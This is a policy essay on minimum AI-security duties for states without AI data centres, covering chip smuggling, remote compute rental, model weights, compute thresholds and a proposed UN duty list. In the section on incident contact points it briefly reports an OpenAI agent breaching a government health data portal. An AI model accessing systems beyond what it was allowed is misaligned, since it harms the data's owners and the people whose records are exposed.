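Outsiders can check whether a state has an AI industry by looking for a company that develops frontier models, a factory that makes advanced AI chips, or a large AI data centre. "Large" needs a numerical cutoff, and one candidate is the threshold in a US export rule of November 2026, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

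The data centre test identifies most of the states with no AI industry, because the few countries with frontier developers or leading chip factories also have AI data centres. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Bóxī Wú of the University of Oxford have mapped where cloud companies rent out AI chips. According to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which summarises their work, 33 countries host such compute, and 24 of them have enough to matter for training advanced models. That leaves about 160 of the 193 UN members with none. The same researchers used the term "Compute Desert" for such places in an earlier paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Governments in these places have no AI data centres on their territory through which to regulate AI.

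The figure of 160 is probably a little high, because the Oxford count covers public cloud services but not private clusters. The 160 also include rich states such as Monaco and Liechtenstein, so a state with no AI industry does not necessarily have low capacity.

The United States and China host most of the world's AI compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself, with the remaining 18 per cent spread across all other countries. Five American companies owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

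Malaysia and Singapore, which feature in many of the smuggling reports, have AI industries and are more like the hubs of the Khan network than like Malawi. TrendForce (2025) describes a Super Micro plant in the Malaysian state of Johor that can produce 5,000 server racks a month, and large data centre projects by Alibaba and Microsoft.

### Transshipment of controlled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares its estimate of this smuggling with one from CNAS, a Washington think tank, and one by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

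| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch's central figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The three estimates are not fully independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes the known cases represent 10 to 80 per cent of the chips diverted.

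Publicly alleged cases of chip smuggling alone total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet ruled on many of them. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips worth $2.5 billion. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian data centres reportedly hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Singapore investigated Megaspeed and several other companies in 2025. In November 2026, Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

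China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because customs services often record imports by country of origin. A server made in Malaysia and sold through a third country might appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures as an export to China.

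Malaysia's trade ministry tried to close this route in July 2025. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced an immediate permit requirement for these movements. The ministry used the catch-all clause of the Strategic Trade Act, which requires 30 days' notice from anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that an unlisted item will serve a restricted activity. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that "restricted activity" in the act refers to weapons of mass destruction. A trader who sends chips to a Chinese company to run a chatbot may therefore fall outside the clause, despite the announcement.

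A later discovery suggests that the permit rule was not enough. A server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and its assembler, Gigabyte of Taiwan, used the serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer. Gigabyte said it had delivered the rack in late 2025, months after the permit rule began, with all the required export permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that the Malaysian government admits it has no specific law to stop chips from being re-exported. Malaysia also doesn't require a licence to import them, so customs officers have no list of arrivals to check against departures. The UAE had planned to license imports of sensitive goods for this reason.

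Poor enforcement also occurs outside transit countries. CNAS (2025) describes the US export-control agency, BIS, as under-resourced, with an enforcement budget that has fallen in real terms while its responsibilities have grown.

A poor state with no data centres is an unlikely route for smuggling on the scale of the two largest cases, because the buyer has to look like a company that could use tens of thousands of chips. An order that size from Malawi would look odd to a supplier. But smuggling also happens in small shipments. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. A university or telephone company in a fairly poor country could plausibly place an order of that size.

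New controls on the hubs could also push smugglers towards countries that nobody is monitoring. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user has an American parent company. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can add more countries. If the Khan case is a guide, the next hubs will have good airports and some computer trade.

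### A foreign-owned data centre on cheap power

A company might build an AI data centre in a poor state because electricity is cheap there and officials ask few questions. The published cases of the past two years, however, come from better-equipped countries. Pacific Forum describes a large Malaysian site that the local conglomerate YTL developed with the Chinese company GDS. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, but the law does not require operators to disclose their users.

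Cheap power alone will not attract such a project. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) identifies weak grids, water shortages and poor network connections as barriers to hosting AI, and low-income states tend to have all three. But these barriers are lower for smaller clusters. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 750 of them need roughly one megawatt, which a small hydroelectric plant could supply. The largest training sites need hundreds of times as much. A poor state could therefore host a cluster big enough to cross the American threshold long before it could host one that trains a frontier model.

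The risk for most poor states is low for now, but it could rise quickly, because a single investor can build a large data centre in a state with no AI industry. The host government would know about the data centre, since somebody has to apply for land and a power connection, and the building is hard to hide. But the government may not know who owns the company behind the application, or who is using the chips from abroad.

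The US rule of November 2026 makes it less attractive to move a data centre just to escape controls. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the site will provide more than a threshold amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in place can also need authorisation if their use changes. Because the rule applies worldwide and depends on who the customers are, it doesn't give smugglers a reason to try another country, as the licence requirement for five named countries does. Its effectiveness still depends on how well operators know their customers.

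### Remote renting through a local company

A customer that cannot buy chips can rent time on someone else's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many are accessible over the internet.

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports to South-East Asia rose while Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them there. Whether this was legal was unclear until late 2026. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited it, which surprised many of the companies involved.

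In one reported case from March 2025, Chinese engineers travelled to Malaysia to build AI models on rented servers with Nvidia chips. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that the Malaysian government was checking the story. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the Malaysian data centre then asked it to register a company locally.

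A state with no AI industry is easier to use for renting chips remotely than for anything that involves hardware, because the chips can be in Johor or Texas and the poor state supplies only a company registration. The US rule applies according to where the local company's ultimate parent is headquartered, so it works only if the cloud provider can identify that parent. FATF's findings on company ownership suggest that few countries' authorities could reliably give the provider this information. North Korea has used weakly supervised ship registries and front companies in much the same way. The known AI cases involve Singapore and Malaysia, so the danger to poorer states is an inference from those older patterns, though a fairly strong one.

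The cloud provider is better placed than the company registry to notice a problem, because it knows how many chips the customer uses and who pays the bill. It can also refuse service. Nvidia already requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. Under the new US rule, if a data centre operator can't or won't explain who its customers are, that is a red flag the chip exporter has to resolve before the sale.

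### Hosting or copying model weights

Customs officers have no realistic chance of stopping model weights at the border. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Most people who want a copy would download it instead of carrying it across.

Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to use. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, whose weights the developers keep secret. Suppose a poor state responds to the release of a powerful closed model by making it a crime to hold an unlicensed copy, and the law takes a year to pass. By then, an open model of similar ability would have been on the internet for about eight months. The UAE and Malaysia both took much longer than a year to pass their export-control laws.

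A local ban would also hurt people who use open models for good reasons. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that most countries with model projects adapt open models to their own languages and needs, because that costs far less than building a frontier model. A health ministry that wants a chatbot in Chichewa has few options besides adapting an open model.

The four-month lag between closed and open models is an average, and a particular dangerous ability could stay limited to closed models for longer. If developers stopped releasing their best open models and the lag grew to two years, stolen closed weights would be worth much more, and laws against holding them would matter more. Even then, the most useful safeguards would be at the developer and at the data centres where it runs the model. A developer worried about security in a poor state can choose not to store its weights there.

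According to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the United States' AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to AI model weights, with broad exemptions. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Running a large model is harder than copying it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a one-terabyte model takes at least 13 of them, and serving thousands of users takes many more. Smaller models need much less. A government worried about large-scale use therefore has more to gain from monitoring data centres than from searching for files, and a state without data centres has little to monitor.

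### Misuse by people on a state's territory

People can misuse AI from any country with an internet connection, including the 160 states without AI compute. The North Korean IT workers reported in Equatorial Guinea, for example, would not have needed a local data centre to use AI. Misuse of this kind is the route that poor states are most likely to see, although their lack of an AI industry has very little to do with it.

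How local police can help depends on whether the model is closed or open. A company that runs a closed model can see a suspicious account and close it, but it can't arrest anyone. If the offender runs an open model on his own computer, no company sees his requests, and police may learn of them only after a crime. In both cases, the state needs investigators who can handle digital evidence, a law that covers the fraud or the attack, and a way to answer foreign requests for help. Resolution 1373 already requires states to help with foreign investigations of terrorism. The same skills would also be useful against ordinary cybercrime at home, since local banks and hospitals are targets too.

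### Comparisons with nuclear material and money

People who design AI controls often borrow from nuclear safeguards or banking rules, which are better suited to chips than to model weights.

| | AI chips | Model weights | Nuclear material | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated is supply? | Very: one company makes almost all the leading chips | Closed models: a few developers; open models: anyone can supply a copy | Few countries can enrich uranium | A few major currencies, but banks everywhere |
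| Can outsiders see it? | Large data centres, yes; a few servers, no | No | Often, with inspectors and radiation detectors | In bank records; cash is hard to follow |
| Can people copy it? | No | Yes, perfectly and almost free | No | No, apart from forgeries |
| Who already holds the records? | Chip and server makers, cloud companies | The developer, if the model is closed; nobody, if it is open | Plant operators, regulators and the IAEA | Banks in nearly every country |

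AI chips, like nuclear material, are hard for a rival to make. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's products provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. A few companies could therefore track most new chips, much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

The comparison with nuclear material fails once chips have been sold. Nuclear material is dangerous wherever it is, so the missing fuel rods in Kinshasa gave the Congolese government a reason to act. A chip's danger depends on what somebody computes with it, and that person may be on another continent. Chips also have many ordinary uses, emit no radiation for border guards to detect, and are outperformed by newer chips within a few years. An inspector can confirm that no chips are missing from a data centre without learning what they were used for. The comparison barely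 applies to model weights. The IAEA can check whether a kilogram of uranium is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.

Financial regulation is a better guide to the remote renting of computing power, because banks and cloud companies both deal directly with their customers and can refuse to serve them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that cloud companies check their largest customers as banks do, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats cloud companies as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators.

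But FATF's reason for supervising every country doesn't apply to compute. Nearly every country has banks, and each bank can let dirty money into the system. Few countries have companies that rent out AI compute on a large scale, and most of the biggest are American. A poor state that copied the financial model would set up a supervisor with no companies to supervise. Its company register would still matter, because a cloud company in Virginia may depend on it to identify a customer. Another difference is that a court can sometimes freeze laundered money and return it, but closing a customer's cloud account does not take back a model that the customer has already trained and copied.

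Most of the records that would help a transit country are held abroad, as the UAE found when it asked European governments about their export licences. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

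## Drafting minimum AI duties for those states

As of the start of December 2026, the Security Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution requiring all states to control frontier AI, as resolution 1540 does for weapons of mass destruction. There is still time to decide what such a resolution should require of a state with no AI industry.

### Where the talks stand

On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, all then members of the Council, issued a statement on AI and security that took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center says the statement's careful wording reflects divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in the matter. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI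 risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The United States can veto any binding resolution, and it opposes global rules. At a Council meeting in September 2026, the US representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). President Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

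The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum for every UN member. Nearly 170 states sent representatives to its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) found that their statements offered very little on where states could work to keep AI from threatening peace or security. Access to the technology was the only recurring theme that might produce commitments. The forum meets again in New York in May 2027.

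The United States and China have made more progress with each other, through agreements that require nothing of third countries. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They planned to share testing methods and open a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

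The US chip rule of November 2026 affects third countries. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The department could respond with import restrictions or by adding names to its Entity List, which limits what foreign parties can buy from American suppliers. A country could therefore suffer for having weak controls, even though no UN body has required it to adopt such controls.

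### Proposals that would reach every state

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published a draft treaty in 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, and members would have to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts and fit in a university computer room. A state with no AI industry would have little to declare, but it would have to search its universities, banks and telephone companies to confirm that.

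*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies, after checking each state's rules and enforcement against a common standard. Certified states would restrict their AI trade with uncertified ones. The penalty resembles the grey list, but governments would impose it directly instead of leaving it to banks. A state with no AI industry would still have to show that it could regulate AI companies, or risk losing access to chips. A short form of certification for such states would avoid this.

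Other writers want to extend resolution 1540 itself. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that the resolution already covers an autonomous AI system specially designed to deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, but seems to leave out dual-use AI. She wants the Council to widen it, with guidelines on how to apply the new provisions. The gap may be smaller than she suggests, because the resolution's definition of "related materials" includes technology on national control lists that could help to develop these weapons. A government could arguably list some AI tools now.

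Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* proposes either amending resolution 1540 or adopting a separate UN resolution on emerging technologies. She also observes that AI models can't be locked up like nuclear material, which is a good reason not to apply paragraph 3 of resolution 1540 to AI unchanged. Even Germany could not fulfil a duty to "account for and secure" copies of a model, and Malawi would be less able to.

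### What a full-scale duty would probably produce

If the Council adopted a 1540-style resolution on AI, every state would have to outlaw dangerous AI work by private groups, license and inspect data centres, control the export and transit of chips, and report on all of it. States' record on the earlier duties supports four predictions.

- Bans would come long before inspections, just as states have recorded far more prohibitions under resolution 1540 than measures for securing materials.
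- Most states would send one report, some of them many years late, and few would keep it up to date.
- Control lists would quickly become outdated. Many states still had an old chemical weapons list in force five years after it changed, and Nvidia brings out at least two new generations of chips in that time.
- The monitors would spend much of their effort on states where there was nothing to monitor, because a standard form gives an empty country as many questions as a busy one.

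Putting a five-person office in each of the 160 or so states without AI compute would take about 800 trained officials and achieve little, because these states have no AI data centres to supervise. Few of them could find the staff. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Geneva meeting that countries of the global South generally lack capacity in technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, Xinhua).

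The prediction could be too pessimistic for states that depend on the chip trade. Malaysia introduced a permit rule for AI chips in 2025, and in November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. But Malaysia has a large industry to protect and was under heavy American pressure, and neither is true of most states without data centres.

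### A minimum list

A shorter set of duties could apply to every state in the same words but make very little work for most of them. It might read as follows:

1. Name an office that will answer questions about AI incidents, chips and data centres within two working days.
2. Notify an international secretariat before connecting any data centre with a planned supply of 10 megawatts or more to the grid.
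3. When another government or a chip supplier sends serial numbers and a reason for concern, check import records, visit the address and reply within 30 days.
4. Give no safe haven to anyone who carries out training that an international agreement bans.
5. Allow no data centre, or group of linked data centres, to start work if it could perform 10²⁶ operations within 90 days, until licensing, customer checks and outside inspection are in place.

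The working days below are guesses for a small administration.

| Duty | Staff time | Skill needed | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point | 5 days a year | Ordinary office work | Little by itself, but the other duties depend on it |
| Notice of large sites | 3 days per site | Reading an application for power | Large projects that nobody abroad knows about |
| Chip tracing | 3 days per request | Customs records and a site visit | Some smuggling, mostly in transit countries |
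| No safe haven | 20 days once, for drafting | Legal drafting; foreign experts for any actual case | None until a ban exists, then possibly a lot |
| Duties above the threshold | None until somebody applies, then a full-time team | High, and mostly borrowed at first | Large training runs outside any supervision |

The contact point takes few resources to maintain but is easy to neglect. Officials change jobs, so a list of names would soon be out of date. An office that already answers calls at night, such as the police bureau that deals with INTERPOL, would be a safer choice. The secretariat could test it by calling twice a year.

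A contact point also has some value for the state that runs it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions an Australian report that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so the victim of an AI incident may be outside the country that built the model. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that before the US-China channel can work, both countries must require AI companies to report serious incidents and agree on which are serious enough to pass on, and that they will probably need dedicated technical staff. A state with no AI companies can receive a warning without any of this, as long as someone answers and knows which hospital or power company to call.

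Chip tracing would rarely take much time. If each of the 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS identified had led to a request, Vietnam, India and Malaysia would each have received five or six a year. The true number of diversions is surely higher, but most states without an AI industry would receive fewer requests than these three countries.

The tracing duty should also bind exporting states. Malaysia and the UAE have had to ask foreign governments for details of sales to their own territory. A poor state cannot check an address it does not have, so exporting governments should have to include the serial numbers and the buyer's details with any tracing request.

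The rule against safe havens is the hardest of the five to write now, because no international agreement in force bans any kind of AI training. A state could create the offence now and let a minister add the banned activities later, but some courts would object to a crime that does not yet ban anything. Starting with powers to preserve evidence, enter a data centre and cut off its electricity would be simpler. The offence still matters in the long run, because extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Without a local offence, police cannot bring charges at home either, as the Khan case showed in Malaysia.

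### Working out the threshold

How long a training run takes depends on the number of operations it needs, the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, known as utilisation:

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

American AI laws have used 10²⁶ training operations as a threshold for frontier models. An H100 chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. A supply of 100 megawatts can run about 75,000 of these chips, along with cooling and other equipment. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips together perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in 39 days.

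The newer Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks are about two and a half times as fast. Each needs roughly 2 kilowatts with cooling, so the same power supply runs fewer chips but supports more computing in total.

| Power supply | H100 chips | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Blackwell chips | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 750 | 10.7 years | 500 | 6.3 years |
| 10 MW | 7,500 | 13 months | 5,000 | 7.6 months |
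| 100 MW | 75,000 | 39 days | 50,000 | 23 days |

These figures support a notice requirement at 10 megawatts. A smaller site would take most of a year or longer to reach 10²⁶ operations on Blackwell chips. An official at the electricity company can apply the test without knowing anything about AI. The requirement will also cover some ordinary data centres, but a mistaken notice creates only a few days' work.

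The heavier duties should depend on computing capacity, because a limit set in megawatts allows more computing with each new generation of chips. The fifth duty's limit of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days equals about 43 megawatts of H100s but only 26 megawatts of Blackwell chips. The US rule also uses computing capacity. Its limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles), equivalent to about 750 H100s or 300 Blackwell chips.

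These limits could prove too loose. Training with 8-bit numbers can roughly halve the times in the table. Better methods can also produce the same ability with fewer operations, so somebody would have to review the 10²⁶ figure every year or two. The largest training runs have probably passed it already.

The threshold also does little about inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. A 5-megawatt site could hold 3,750 H100s, enough to run nearly 290 copies of a model that needs 13 chips, without having to give notice. Each copy could serve many users or run many automated agents. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such a site would also cover many harmless businesses. The company that rents out the chips is better placed to notice misuse of inference.

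Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, is a more direct way round the rule. Three 9-megawatt sites full of Blackwell chips would each stay below the notice limit, but together they could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 86 days. In practice it would take a little longer because data has to travel between the sites. The US rule counts linked data centres together, and a minimum duty should do the same. If the sites are in three countries, no host government can see the total, so the owner would have to declare it. The chip suppliers could check the declaration against their sales.

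### Exporters, cloud companies or host states

Responsibility for the same control can fall on the company that sells the chips, the company that rents them out, or the government of the country where the chips are located.

| | What it can see | What it can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exporters | Serial numbers, buyers and delivery addresses | Refuse a sale | They lose sight of the chips after a resale |
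| Cloud companies and data centre operators | Customers, payments and how many chips each customer uses | Refuse or cut off service | They can misjudge a customer's real owner, or choose not to look |
| Host states | Land, power connections, imports and company records | Enter a building, seize equipment and make arrests | They rarely know what the chips are computing |

The US rule places duties on both chip suppliers and data centre operators. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers include companies from restricted countries. Operators that already provide such companies with computing power above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. A few hundred well-paid compliance officers at these suppliers and operators can probably do more than the same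 number of officials spread over 160 governments.

But the American rule has gaps that a poor state should know about. BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing people from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions on American technology. The limit on remote access therefore depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on how dangerous the training is. A European company could train a risky model in a poor country without triggering the limit. A data centre that used only Chinese chips might also fall outside American law.

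The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to its export regulations, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the new rule appears to assert wider authority than before. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access. If a court struck down the part of the rule covering remote access, host states would have only their own safeguards, if they had any.

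It makes sense to give the daily work to exporters and cloud companies and leave host states only the tasks that require a government. A notice requirement based on power use covers any large site, regardless of who made its chips or where its owner is from. Exporting countries can also compare the notices with their sales records. If a supplier has sold 5,000 chips to an address where nobody has reported a large data centre, either the site exists but was not reported or the chips have gone elsewhere.

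### Whether dormant duties leave havens

The main danger of waiting for a threshold is that developers can build data centres faster than governments can pass laws. In 2024 the AI company xAI fitted out an old factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips in about four months, while the export laws of the UAE and Malaysia took years. A developer looking for a place without rules could build a data centre, train a model and leave before the host government had a law in place.

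The fifth duty deals with this by making refusal the default. The electricity company must not connect the site until the safeguards exist, so a government that does nothing has still complied. This takes one clause in a statute and no experts. Generators on the site would get around a ban on connection, so the clause should also forbid the site to operate until the safeguards exist. A gas plant or a field of generators big enough to supply 26 megawatts is also hard to hide.

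A default does not help if the government wants the project, as Namibia's government wanted its munitions factory. A poor state may well welcome the largest foreign investment in its history. Officials might split the project into several permits or sign off on an inspection that never took place. Exporters are the better safeguard in that case, because they can withhold the chips if the host state hasn't sent a notice.

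A state that has never built a regulator will struggle to build one in a hurry, as supporters of uniform duties can fairly say. Regular practice matters, but an office with no data centres to inspect gets none. The state would be better prepared if it agreed in advance to admit a standing team of foreign inspectors. The company that wants to build can pay for their time. A regional regulator could take over later if several countries attracted large sites.

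Giving every state the same duties also has political value. A Council resolution that named only the weak states would seem to accuse them, and some of the worst gaps have been in rich places. Under the minimum list, the rules are the same for everyone but the workload varies, so France would face the fifth duty many times a year while Malawi might never face it.

### Access and a voice in return

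Even a light duty requires poor states to help contain risks that mostly arise elsewhere, and they want something in return. In the written consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). India told the Security Council in November that AI must not deepen existing inequalities, though it also called misuse by terrorists a matter of grave concern (ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026)).

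That month a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft resolution on AI that takes up this demand, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing nations, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Its co-sponsors included North Korea and Burkina Faso, one of the low-income states with the weakest FATF grades. Supporters may have had different aims, and some may have voted with Russia for reasons unrelated to this demand.

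Giving poor states access to computing power need not undermine the controls. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, renting 100 H100s all year would cost $1.75 million per state, or about $88 million for 50 states. Each state could adapt open models to local languages and run them for schools or clinics, but 100 chips would be less than a seventh of the US limit and of little use for frontier training. The chips could stay in a supervised data centre abroad, so the states would have none to smuggle.

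A proposed UN fund for AI could pay for some of this, but in July the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

The UAE's plans for nuclear power helped to advance its export controls, which suggests that such a bargain can work. A government that wants computing power might likewise pass a data centre law to get it. But rich countries could turn access into another penalty. If a ministry missed a deadline and the supplier cut off the country's chips, clinics and universities would lose a service because of a fault they could not correct. It would be fairer to make only extra access depend on the first three duties and to protect a basic amount from any dispute.

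A say in the rules costs less money but may be harder to obtain. At a UN summit in Geneva, an interviewer asked Baerbock how the UN could give the global South more than "a performative seat at the table", and she replied that agreement among 193 states was almost impossible (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A smaller body would have to act quickly on the threshold, because chips change every year or two. States with no AI industry could still hold some of its seats, and a rule that their duties can increase only if most of them consent would protect them from an ever-growing list.
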